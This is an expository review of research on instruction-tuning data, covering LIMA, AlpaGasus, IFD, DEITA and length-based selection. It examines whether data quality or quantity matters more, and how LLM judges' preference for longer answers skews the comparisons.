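Wang and colleagues tested whether adding more Self-Instruct data kept improving a model. They trained GPT-3 on samples of different sizes, from the 175 seed tasks alone to all of the roughly 52,000 instructions. The people who wrote the 252 test instructions then rated each model's responses. Ratings rose with sample size up to about 16,000 instructions, then barely changed.

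The dataset size at which gains stop depends on the test. GPT-3's score on the 119 kinds of research task measured by word overlap levelled off after a few hundred generated instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that adding more didn't help because the instructions were too unlike those tasks.

Increasing the dataset from 16,000 to 52,000 instructions brought almost no gain, but having text-davinci-003 rewrite the responses improved the ratings by 10%. With a limited budget, improving the responses seemed a better use of money than adding more instructions.

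However, the improved dataset was as large as the original, so the experiment did not compare a small, good dataset with a large, mediocre one. It shows that better responses help when the number of examples stays the same, and that extra examples of the original kind add little after a point.

### LIMA's thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made that comparison by training LLaMA 65B on exactly 1,000 examples, with responses from people instead of a teacher model. The name stands for "Less Is More for Alignment", where alignment means training a model to respond as users would like.

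| Source | Examples | Average response in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Stories posted on Reddit | 150 | 274 |
| Natural Instructions, a collection of research tasks | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the paper's authors | 200 | 334 |

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on each other's posts. Zhou and colleagues took the highest-scoring questions from each site, with the top answer if it scored at least 10. They dropped answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. They picked the Reddit stories by hand and kept a uniform tone in the answers they wrote themselves. They wanted varied prompts with responses in one consistent style.

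"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" compares LIMA, a fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, with another copy of LLaMA 65B trained on the 52,000 Alpaca examples. Crowd workers compared the two models' responses to 300 prompts and preferred LIMA's more often. They also rated LIMA's response as equal to or better than text-davinci-003's on 65% of the prompts and GPT-4's on 43%. Both percentages include ties.

LIMA beat a copy of Alpaca trained on 52 times as many examples, but the datasets also differed in other ways. People wrote LIMA's responses, while text-davinci-003 wrote Alpaca's under a word limit. LIMA's responses average about 685 tokens and Alpaca's fewer than 60, so LIMA's dataset has about 2% as many examples but nearly a quarter as much response text. Zhou and colleagues also made more passes through their dataset. They used a version of LIMA from between the 5th and 10th epochs, when it had trained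 on 3.4 to 6.9 million response tokens, counting repeats. If the Alpaca copy had Stanford's usual three epochs, it trained on about nine million, so the two runs differed much less in response tokens than in number of examples.

Longer training responses also lead to longer answers, which raters tend to like. And Zhou and colleagues picked the final version of LIMA by hand, based on its responses to 50 separate prompts. They probably didn't do the same for the Alpaca copy.

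The test may have favoured LIMA slightly too. One group of the paper's authors wrote training prompts and another wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, but the groups had shared some ideas. Zhou and colleagues graded LIMA's responses to 50 of the test prompts and rated half of them excellent. For 43 of those prompts, the training data contained an example with a related format. On 20 prompts without a related example, 45% of the responses were excellent, which suggests, though the sample is small, that LIMA was not just repeating familiar formats.

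Separating the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their source would require training the same model on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, or on 52,000 examples as good as LIMA's. The second dataset would be very hard to produce, and Zhou and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is the effort of writing such examples.

### Filtering, variety and quantity at 7B

Zhou and colleagues' smaller experiments with LLaMA 7B come closer to isolating what mattered. They trained most of these models on 2,000 examples, because training a model this size on 1,000 was less stable. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of five responses to each test prompt on a scale from 1 to 6.

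| What changed | Datasets compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Stack Exchange with and without the filters | 0.5 points higher with the filters |
| Variety of prompts | Filtered Stack Exchange and wikiHow | Significantly higher with Stack Exchange |
| Number of examples | Filtered Stack Exchange, up to 16 times as many | No improvement |

The gain from filtering is large for a six-point scale. But the filters select for length and style as well as for high scores from Stack Exchange users, so "quality" here partly means resembling an assistant's answer.

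wikiHow's articles are generally good, but every prompt is a "how to" question. Its responses are also more than three times as long as Stack Exchange's, so a preference for length is unlikely to explain why the model trained on Stack Exchange did better. Variety is a plausible explanation, although, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the two sites differ in other ways.

The test of quantity is the best controlled of the three, since the source and the filters stayed the same. But the sampling method takes the highest-scoring questions first, so the larger datasets probably contained more of the less popular ones, and a slight drop in quality could have hidden a small benefit from size. The test also measured only helpfulness on open-ended prompts, not skills such as arithmetic.

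A further experiment showed that a model can quickly learn a new form of interaction. LIMA was trained on 1,000 examples that included no conversations, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test chats. Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to the training data and trained the 65B model again. The new version failed on 1 of 46 turns, and its share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%.

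### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explain these results with their superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment teaches it which of the many formats it has seen to use with people. If so, the model has little left to learn, and a small set of examples should be enough.

The hypothesis resembles Gudibande and colleagues' argument about imitation, but it is broader. They argued mainly about knowledge, while Zhou and colleagues also include capabilities, such as solving math problems.

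LIMA's results fit the hypothesis, but they are weak evidence for its claim about capabilities. The test prompts asked for things like advice, recipes and stories, where format and tone matter a great deal. If later training can improve a model's reasoning, this kind of comparison would probably not show it.

### AlpaGasus and the 9,229 best Alpaca examples

Chen and colleagues avoided LIMA's main problem by selecting examples from Alpaca's own data, so text-davinci-003 had written every response in both the full dataset and the selected subset. They asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of all 52,002 responses from 0 to 5, and 9,229 of them (17.75%) received at least 4.5. They then trained LLaMA 7B and 13B on these examples with Stanford's settings and called the result AlpaGasus.

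GPT-4 compared AlpaGasus with Alpaca on 730 prompts from four test sets, seeing each pair of responses in both orders. It favoured AlpaGasus on all four sets at both model sizes. Because one OpenAI model had chosen the data and another judged the results, this preference could reflect a bias common to both models. Chen and colleagues therefore had three people compare the 13B models on 160 of the prompts. By majority vote, AlpaGasus won 63 comparisons, tied 64 and lost 33. Excluding ties, it won 66%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 75%, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

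Chen and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their conclusion that low-quality examples had been harming Alpaca. ChatGPT gave scores in half-point steps, and with a cutoff of 4.0 instead of 4.5, about 39,000 examples remained. A 7B model trained on those did better than Alpaca on two test sets and no better on the other two, so removing the 13,000 lowest-rated examples had little effect. The clear improvement came only after Chen and colleagues also removed about 30,000 examples with a score of 4.0, many of which must have been usable.

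ChatGPT gave a score of 4.0 to a response comparing commercial and investment banks, describing it as "mostly accurate" but short on specific examples and detail about regulation. The rating was supposed to measure accuracy, but here it also measured thoroughness. Huawei's review suggested that only a minority of Alpaca's records had serious faults, so a filter that removes 82% of the records must be removing mostly sound examples. Other scoring methods define quality differently.

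AlpaGasus also provides evidence that more examples are better within the selected data. Chen and colleagues drew random samples of 3,000 and 6,000 from the 9,229 selected examples and trained a model on each. The model trained on all 9,229 did best on every test set, and matching Alpaca took about 6,000 examples.

The benchmark scores were less favourable to AlpaGasus. Chen and colleagues included models trained on random samples of about 9,000 Alpaca examples:

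| Benchmark | 7B, random 9,000 | 7B, selected 9,229 | 7B, all 52,002 | 13B, selected 9,229 | 13B, all 52,002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 | 46.12 | 47.89 |
| HumanEval | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 | 15.86 | 15.74 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic | 25.88 | 26.03 | 25.87 | 34.40 | 33.84 |
| BBH, difficult reasoning tasks | 31.89 | 33.76 | 33.01 | 38.92 | 38.67 |

AlpaGasus leads Alpaca on three of the four benchmarks, as Chen and colleagues stress, but mostly by tiny margins. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the lead is less than one problem at either model size. The largest difference is on MMLU, where Alpaca, trained on the full data, scored about two points higher at both sizes. Models trained on the selected examples beat those trained on the random ones on every benchmark, although some of these gaps are also very small.

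The filter removed coding examples at a higher rate than the dataset as a whole. Chen and colleagues searched the dataset for the names of four programming languages and found 718 examples. Only 85 survived the filter, a loss of 88%, compared with 82% overall. They blame this for AlpaGasus's weak results on coding prompts, one of 7 skills out of 29 on which it had no advantage over Alpaca. The explanation is reasonable but hard to confirm, since only about 42 more coding examples would have survived at the average rate, and the HumanEval scores don't show a loss. Still, a filter that scores examples one at a time can unintentionally change the balance of a dataset.

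### Unequal numbers of gradient steps

Chen and colleagues trained each pair of models for the same number of epochs. That sounds fair, but a pass through a smaller dataset is shorter. A gradient step is one update of the model's parameters, and with a batch size of 128 and three epochs, the numbers of steps for the 7B models are

$$\frac{3\times 9{,}229}{128}\approx 216\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{3\times 52{,}002}{128}\approx 1{,}219$$

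Alpaca had 5.6 times as many training updates as AlpaGasus. The 13B models trained for five epochs, which came to about 2,031 updates for Alpaca and about 361 for AlpaGasus.

The difference in the number of updates could have helped either model. Alpaca's extra updates may explain part of its lead on MMLU, but more updates also move a model further from the base model and closer to patterns in its training data, such as Alpaca's short answers. If about 200 steps are enough to learn to follow instructions, the other 1,000 might make the answers worse, and a model trained on any 9,000 examples would then have an advantage over one trained on the full dataset. The AlpacaFarm result is consistent with this, since 10,000 unfiltered records did about as well as the full dataset.

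The random sample of 9,000 controls for training length, because it produces almost the same number of steps as the selected data. GPT-4 preferred AlpaGasus to the model trained on this sample at both model sizes, so ChatGPT's ratings picked out more useful examples for that test. Later studies made this comparison with random subsets on a much larger scale. But the control can't show whether AlpaGasus beat the full Alpaca because of better data or shorter training. Testing that would require stopping the full run after 216 steps, or training each model for as long as suits its dataset.

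The same problem affects the comparison of 3,000, 6,000 and 9,229 selected examples. The smallest run would have had only about 70 updates, so it may have done worst simply because it ended too soon. Chen and colleagues also filtered Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 human-written examples, down to 2,996. For that experiment, they mention training the 7B models for ten epochs to avoid undertraining, although their table of settings gives three.

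The choice of training settings can reverse a result. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, compared LIMA's 1,000 examples with the 1,000 longest examples from Alpaca. They trained LLaMA 2 7B on each dataset with 16 combinations of learning rate, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of epochs, and used GPT-4o to judge the responses. The Alpaca examples came out ahead with at least five of the combinations, and LIMA's with at least two others.

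Moon and colleagues also found that 15 epochs worked much better than three for datasets this small, though most of the studies they surveyed had used three. With 1,000 examples and a batch size of 128, three epochs is only about 23 updates. Under the best settings they tried, the long Alpaca examples were arguably better than LIMA's. Selecting the longest responses requires no assessment of their quality, so this suggests that length accounts for part of LIMA's success against the full Alpaca data.

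### Mathematics and coding keep improving with more examples

If the superficial alignment hypothesis holds for capabilities, a model's math scores should level off after a small number of examples, as its conversational ability does. Researchers began testing this within months of LIMA's publication.

*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) describes LLaMA and LLaMA 2 models trained on different amounts of the GSM8K training set, from one thirty-second of its roughly 7,500 problems to all of them. Accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the data doubled, most steadily from one eighth of the data upwards. Better base models gained less from each doubling, presumably because they had learned more mathematics in pre-training. Their smaller gains are consistent with the hypothesis, but the continued rise in accuracy as data was added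 is not.

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*, compared mathematics, coding and general conversation. They trained LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on subsets of three datasets, with the smallest subset of each containing one example in 256:

| Ability and test | Smallest and largest dataset | What happened as the data grew |
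|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, GSM8K | 430 to 110,142 | Kept improving at every model size |
| Coding, HumanEval | 78 to 20,022 | Irregular at 7B and 13B, steady improvement at 33B |
| Conversation, MT-Bench | 336 to 86,060 | Most of the gain by about 1,000 examples, then slow improvement |

As Dong and colleagues say, the result for conversation supports LIMA. In mathematics, however, the same base models, trained in the same way, can keep learning from more than 100,000 examples. These examples include several solutions to each of the 7,500 GSM8K problems, so even additional solutions to the same problems may have helped.

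Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested newer models, including Llama 3, on up to 10,000 examples per task. On mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require two steps, accuracy $P$ roughly followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

The constant $b$ depends on the model and the task. If $b$ were 5, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by $2^{1/5}$, or about 1.15. The formula can only hold over a limited range, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but accuracy didn't plateau early.

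GPT-4o also sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the data grew. A model trained on 100 math examples can therefore seem to have learned the task because it formats its answers correctly, even though many are still wrong.

Their most telling experiment uses LIMA's own data. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and others on 1,000 examples of a single task. GPT-4o then chose between the responses, using the judging prompt from LIMA:

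| Test | Accuracy with LIMA's examples | Accuracy with task examples | GPT-4o preferred LIMA-trained model | GPT-4o preferred task-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Two-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On GSM8K, the GPT-4o judge overwhelmingly preferred the LIMA-trained model, even though it solved fewer than a third as many problems as the other model. Its answers were fuller and chattier, and GPT-4o apparently rewarded the style without checking the arithmetic. The preference did not appear on the two-step questions, so judges don't always make this mistake. But a comparison like LIMA's could miss a large difference in ability this way.

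Raghavendra and colleagues also challenged the claim about knowledge. They trained Llama 3 8B on a simple question about each of 100 news events that happened after its pre-training data ended. The model then answered 65 of those questions correctly, along with 37 of 100 new questions that required combining an event with another fact. A copy that had first learned to answer two-step questions got 81 and 55 right. Fine-tuning can therefore add facts that a model can use, although both copies still made up details about some events.

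Dong et al. and Raghavendra et al. both trained for three epochs regardless of dataset size, so models with more examples also had more updates. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from longer training rather than from the additional examples. Longer training is unlikely to explain all of the rise, since conversational ability largely levelled off under the same conditions.

### Whether the examples teach skills or draw them out

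Training can raise a model's score by bringing out an ability the base model already had, so a higher score does not prove that the model gained a new one. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* takes roughly this view of post-training, but calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong, because post-training now improves results on demanding reasoning tests and not just the tone of a model's answers.

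Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to settle the matter by measuring how much information it takes to adapt a base model to a task. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define the task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can use the model:

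$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The program might contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or extra parameters, all of which count toward its length in bits. In this version, the hypothesis is that many tasks need only a short program when a pre-trained model is available, but would need a very long one otherwise.

No one can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short ones that worked. None of the three base models they tested solved more than 29.6% of the GSM8K problems unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much data as 545 characters of plain text, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as much. Even their largest programs did not do substantially better. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the best score was 58.4%,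 with a program of 6.2 gigabytes.

The developers' post-trained version of SmolLM3 reached 82.8%, and lengthening its programs beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training makes abilities from pre-training easier to reach. But the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, and the score rose by 24 points, so the model may well have learned some mathematics during post-training too.

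These measurements help explain why both sides could find evidence for their views. Very little information can bring out much of what a strong base model can do, while the last few points of a score can take hundreds of times more. The new definition is also easier to defend than the original because it doesn't specify how short a program must be or how high the target score must be. It is compatible with scores that keep rising, but no longer implies that 1,000 examples are enough.

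Some developers still use far larger datasets. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) used about 8.3 million examples for instruction tuning, including 3.5 million in mathematics and 3.2 million in code. The 767,000 conversational examples alone are more than 700 times as many as LIMA used. *LIMO* (2025), in contrast, extends LIMA's argument to mathematics, using a few hundred detailed reasoning traces and a base model that already contains a great deal of mathematical knowledge.

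## What "data quality" means and how it is scored

LIMA selected popular answers in a consistent style, while AlpaGasus kept the Alpaca examples that ChatGPT rated most accurate. Both papers called the result high-quality data. Other researchers have scored examples by a model's loss, the complexity of the instruction, or length. These scores often identify different examples as good, and several of them favour long responses, as LLM judges also tend to do.

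### Instruction-following difficulty

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, measured how much an instruction helps a model predict the response. A model computes the average loss per token of the response twice, once with the instruction in front of it and once without. The instruction-following difficulty (IFD) is the ratio of the two losses:

$$\text{IFD}=\frac{L(\text{response}\mid\text{instruction})}{L(\text{response})}$$

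If the ratio is close to 0, the instruction makes the response easy to predict, so the model has little left to learn from the example. If it is close to 1, the instruction barely helps, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the model can't yet follow it. If it is above 1, the instruction makes the response harder to predict, and they discard the example because the instruction and response probably don't belong together.

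The scoring model is LLaMA 7B trained for one epoch on 1,000 Alpaca examples, ten from each of 100 clusters of similar instructions. Li and colleagues published its losses for several Alpaca examples. The last column below gives an alternative version of the score calculated from the same losses.

| Alpaca example | Loss without instruction | Loss with instruction | IFD | IFD from perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
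| Describe the coronavirus briefly | 0.761 | 0.696 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Summarize a conversation about car maintenance | 1.667 | 0.599 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Name the emotion in a tweet | 6.593 | 0.601 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| Quote a famous line from *Pride and Prejudice* | 0.497 | 0.026 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

This measure rates the coronavirus description as a good example and the tweet as a poor one. The tweet reads "I'm so frustrated right now!!" and its response, "Frustration", is correct. A model could hardly guess that word without the tweet, but can easily guess it after reading the tweet. The coronavirus response names its subject in its first word, so the remaining 85 words are almost as predictable without the instruction. The score therefore probably favours long responses that make sense on their own, and it doesn't measure whether they are true.

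The tasks with high and low scores fit this explanation. Among the 5% of Alpaca examples with the highest IFD, the most common instructions are to write stories, make lists and explain concepts. Among the lowest 5%, the most common are to rewrite, edit or classify a sentence.

The alternative version, from *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), replaces each loss with a perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. The score then depends on the difference between the two losses instead of their ratio, which can change the ranking. The Austen quotation scores lowest of the four examples under the first version and second highest under the alternative.

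The score also depends on the model that computes it. *Superfiltering* compares scores from LLaMA 2 7B with scores from GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. The two models' rankings of the Alpaca data had a correlation of 0.68, but their top 5% selections shared only 28% of their examples. Students trained on either selection still beat a student trained on the full dataset, according to GPT-4. The kind of example may therefore matter more than the specific examples chosen.

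In the 2023 experiments, LLaMA 7B trained on the top 5% of Alpaca, about 2,600 examples, did better than Alpaca in a small human test, with 49 wins, 25 ties and 26 losses. It also had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval, 34.7% compared with 26.5% for Alpaca. But it scored lower on MMLU, 36.5% compared with Alpaca's 41.7%, and had no advantage on math and coding prompts. Selecting stories and explanations seems to have improved the kind of answer that judges compare, while making performance somewhat worse elsewhere.

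Difficult examples aren't necessarily the most helpful. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, placed each example in a prompt ahead of related tasks and measured its helpfulness by how much it lowered the IFD of those tasks. They used Alpaca-GPT4, which keeps Alpaca's instructions but has responses from GPT-4. The 10% most difficult examples and the 10% most helpful ones shared 10.1% of their members, about what two random selections would share. Over the whole dataset, the correlation between difficulty and helpfulness was 0.39. The paper's abstract calls the relationship negative, but this correlation is positive, so difficulty is better described as a weak guide to helpfulness than a misleading one.

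### Complexity, quality and diversity in DEITA

DEITA, a selection method from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, combines three properties:

1. For complexity, ChatGPT rewrites each of 2,000 Alpaca instructions five times, adding constraints, details or reasoning steps. It then sees all six versions together and scores them. A LLaMA 7B model trains on these scores and learns to predict the complexity of any instruction.
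2. For quality, ChatGPT does the same with the responses, making them more helpful, detailed or creative each time. A second LLaMA 7B model learns to predict these scores.
3. For diversity, a program multiplies the two scores, sorts the dataset by the result and works down the list. It skips an example if it is too close to one it has already chosen, judging by the numbers a LLaMA model uses to represent each text. The cutoff is 0.9. The paper calls this a distance, but the rule makes sense only if it is a similarity.

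One of the Alpaca instructions was "Create a birthday wish for someone who loves animals". When ChatGPT scored this instruction and its rewrites together for complexity, it gave the original a 1. It gave a 6 to the most elaborate rewrite, which calls for a "sincere and introspective" greeting that mentions a particular species and includes personal memories. ChatGPT was supposed to reserve that score for questions too complex for it to answer. When it rated the two instructions separately on a ten-point scale, it gave both an 8. Scoring all the versions together separates the scores, but the differences are not always justified.

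The quality scores have a similar problem. When asked for a book about a political movement, a one-sentence response giving a title scored 2, while a paragraph that gave much the same title, described the book in general terms and called it a "must-read" scored 5. The longer response adds praise but hardly any information, and the procedure includes no check that the book exists. If these had been the responses to the two birthday instructions, the combined scores would have been 1 × 2 = 2 and 6 × 5 = 30.

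Liu and colleagues also tested individual scores. They used each score to select 6,000 examples from a larger pool, trained LLaMA 13B on them, and evaluated the trained model on MT-Bench. They used two pools. One had 100,000 examples, about half of them from Alpaca, and the other had 300,000 from newer and generally better datasets.

| Score used for selection | Pool with Alpaca | Better pool |
|---|---|---|
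| DEITA's complexity score | 5.57 | 6.27 |
| DEITA's quality score | 5.67 | 6.19 |
| Response length | 5.65 | 5.94 |
| Instruction length | 4.00 | 5.89 |
| IFD | 2.46 | 5.91 |

In the pool with Alpaca, picking the longest responses worked as well as using a trained quality model. IFD did far worse there, even compared with random selection, which scored 4.93, so a score that works within one dataset may fail on a mixture. IFD may have done worse because a mixed pool contains more mismatched pairs, which it would rank first if the cutoff at 1 failed to remove them.

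### The 1,000 longest responses

*Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used response length alone. It selected the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses, which needs no model and costs nothing. By this measure, the coronavirus description, with an 86-word response, is a better example than the tweet, with a one-word response.

They trained LLaMA 2 7B on these examples and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with those of three other versions on about 1,000 instructions. Against the version trained on LIMA's 1,000 hand-picked examples, the new model won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 28.3%. It also beat a version trained on the full Alpaca dataset and one trained on the 1,000 examples with the highest AlpaGasus ratings. The results were similar with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge.

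ChatGPT had rated most of the 1,000 longest examples 3.5, below AlpaGasus's cutoff of 4.5. So the two selections had almost no examples in common, though both were meant to find the best examples in the same dataset. The judges preferred the model trained on the lower-rated selection.

The advantage was less consistent on other tests. On MT-Bench, LLaMA 2 7B scored 3.96 when trained on the longest responses and 3.95 when trained on LIMA. Mistral 7B scored 5.80 when trained on the longest responses, 6.06 on the AlpaGasus selection and 6.18 on LIMA.

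Zhao and colleagues also averaged scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks, which cover science, academic knowledge, common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. LLaMA 2 7B averaged 53.1% before instruction tuning. Training on the longest responses or on the AlpaGasus selection added about one point, while training on LIMA's examples raised the average to 55.9%. The average was 56.4% when the model was trained on a version of the 1,000 longest examples that GPT-3.5 had criticized and rewritten.

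Training on long responses therefore didn't lower scores on these benchmarks, but it raised them less than training on LIMA's responses did. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that all the models started with the same factual knowledge, so the gains probably reflect better use of it. They left out GSM8K because every model did badly on it, so the average doesn't measure math ability.

### Why judges prefer long answers and how scoring can correct for it

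A longer answer often contains more useful detail, so length is a reasonable clue to quality when a judge can't easily check the content. But it becomes misleading when a model's answers grow longer without getting better. AlpacaEval's designers at first left length uncorrected because people showed a similar preference for longer answers. After developers began competing for places on its leaderboard, Dubois and colleagues showed how easily length could change a result. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

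Their length-controlled score uses logistic regression to estimate how much of a judge's preference comes from length. For a model $m$, an opponent $b$ and an instruction $x$, the probability that the judge prefers $m$ is

$$P=\sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The first term, $\theta_m-\theta_b$, represents the general difference between the models. The second depends on the lengths of their answers, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, where $s$ is the typical spread of the difference in length. The tanh function flattens out, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction.

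After fitting the formula to the judge's decisions, a program sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate. Suppose the term for the model itself is −0.4, the length term is 0.4, and the instruction term is 0. The raw win rate is $\sigma(0)$, or 50%, and the corrected rate is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or about 40%.

The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6% and raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's and Chatbot Arena's rankings from 0.94 to 0.98. But it doesn't completely remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate still varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for. According to *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), the estimate can also be wrong if a model's answers are nearly all longer or nearly all shorter than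 its opponent's, because the regression then has little data for estimating the effect of length.

Newer judges may be less biased toward longer answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them on MT-Bench and found a correlation of less than 0.011 between verdicts and differences in length. But they used only one set of judging instructions, and ordinary pairs of answers differ in many ways besides length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) isolates length better by using 50 pairs in which the longer answer adds words but no new facts. Three of its judges still preferred the longer answers, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where zero means no preference. A Claude model slightly preferred the shorter ones, at −0.12. Whether or not newer judges are less biased, the results from 2023 and early 2024 relied on older ones, mainly GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

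### How much of the gain survives

Zhao and colleagues tried to rule out length as the explanation for their result. In one test, they made the models trained on the full Alpaca data and on the AlpaGasus selection write at least 150 tokens per answer. GPT-4 still preferred the model trained on the longest responses, but forcing a model to continue when it would have stopped is likely to produce padding. In a fairer test, they used prompts to bring the answers of Mistral models to similar lengths, such as 184 tokens on average for the longest-response model and 197 for the full-data model, and the judges still preferred the longest-response model.

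People also agreed with the judges. The model trained on the longest responses won 71% of 425 human votes against the one trained on the full Alpaca dataset. Zhao and colleagues had told the voters to ignore length, though it is hard to know how well anyone can do that.

Rewriting the 1,000 longest responses with GPT-3.5 raised the LLaMA 2 7B model's AlpacaEval win rate from 3.2% to 6.0%, even though the model's answers became slightly shorter. This is further evidence that judges respond to more than length.

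The length-controlled scores are less favourable to length-based selection. Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Instruct-SkillMix*, trained Mistral 7B on different parts of Alpaca-GPT4:

| Training examples | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 longest | 10.1% | 6.88 | −63.4 |
| 5,000 longest | 8.9% | 6.90 | −62.6 |
| About 5,000 at random | 11.1% | 6.86 | −74.4 |
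| All 52,002 | 8.6% | 6.45 | −80.5 |

WildBench uses real user requests, and higher scores (here, those closer to zero) are better. It had no length penalty in this setting, and training on the longest responses clearly beats training on a random sample. That lead disappears on AlpacaEval when length is controlled. Training on either small selection of long responses still works slightly better than training on the full dataset, so part of the gain over full-data training remains, but length may not be what produced it.

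Han and Huang's results for IFD are also mixed. They compared models trained on a selected 10% of each dataset with models trained on all of it. With Llama 3.1 8B and Alpaca-GPT4, the model trained on the selected data scored 1.9 points higher on AlpacaEval before length control and 1.7 points higher after it. They also tested WizardLM, a dataset in which ChatGPT had rewritten instructions to make them harder. There, training on the selected data raised the score by 0.3 points for Llama and 1.2 points for Mistral 7B before length control, but lowered it by 1.9 and 0.9 points after it. Longer answers can therefore account for the whole apparent improvement on WizardLM.

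### Four metrics with equal token budgets

Selecting 1,000 long examples instead of 1,000 short ones also gives a student more text to learn from. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, dealt with this by fixing the number of tokens instead of the number of examples. Their study compares four metrics:

| Metric | How a program computes it |
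|---|---|
| Length | Tokens in the prompt and response together |
| Response ratio | Response tokens divided by prompt tokens |
| Alignment | Similarity in meaning between prompt and response, according to a small language model |
| Semantic density | Average rarity of the words in the response |

Measured in words instead of tokens, and without the template, the response ratio is 86/7 (about 12) for the coronavirus example and 1/12 (about 0.08) for the tweet example.

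For each metric, Necula and colleagues sorted a dataset by score and split it into low, middle and high groups with about the same number of tokens. They trained a separate model on each group. With two base models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B), two datasets (Natural Instructions and FLAN), four metrics and three groups, this took 48 training runs. They evaluated the models by perplexity on held-out examples, where lower is better, and by scores from an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5.

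Response ratio was the most reliable predictor of perplexity. The group with the highest ratios did best for both models and both datasets. Alignment was nearly as useful on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the group with middling alignment did best. That group contained 49% of FLAN's examples with high response ratios. When Necula and colleagues removed those examples and divided the rest again, the middle group lost its advantage. Removing the examples with high alignment hardly changed the results for response ratio, so much of alignment's predictive value seems to have come from response ratio.

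The judge's scores were much less clear. The high-ratio group tended to be near the top, but the ranges for the three groups overlapped heavily. The judge scored answers to only 100 questions at each stage, which could easily be too few to reveal a small difference. Each run used a single random seed, so it is unknown how much the results would change if the same training were repeated.

Even groups with equal token budgets can differ in how many response tokens they contain, and most of the training signal comes from those tokens. In FLAN's high-ratio group, the median prompt has 44 tokens and the median response 24.5. In the other two groups, the medians are 113.5 and 3. Judging by these medians, the high-ratio group gives the student more than ten times as many response tokens for the same total. It may therefore have succeeded because it contains more response text, rather than because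 each response is better.

The datasets also limit what the study can show about Alpaca. Natural Instructions and FLAN consist of research tasks, and no chat model wrote their responses. Many responses are a single label, and even in the high-ratio group of Natural Instructions the median response is nine tokens long. Results from choosing nine-token responses over one-token responses may not apply to choosing long Alpaca responses over ones of average length, about 44 words.

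### Making the claim testable

To test whether data quality matters more than quantity, researchers must first specify which property counts as quality. Selecting by accuracy ratings, IFD or response length yields different examples from the same 52,002 records, so evidence for one measure isn't evidence for the others. A test also needs to check that the chosen property, rather than something correlated with it, explains the result, as Necula and colleagues did when they separated alignment from response ratio.

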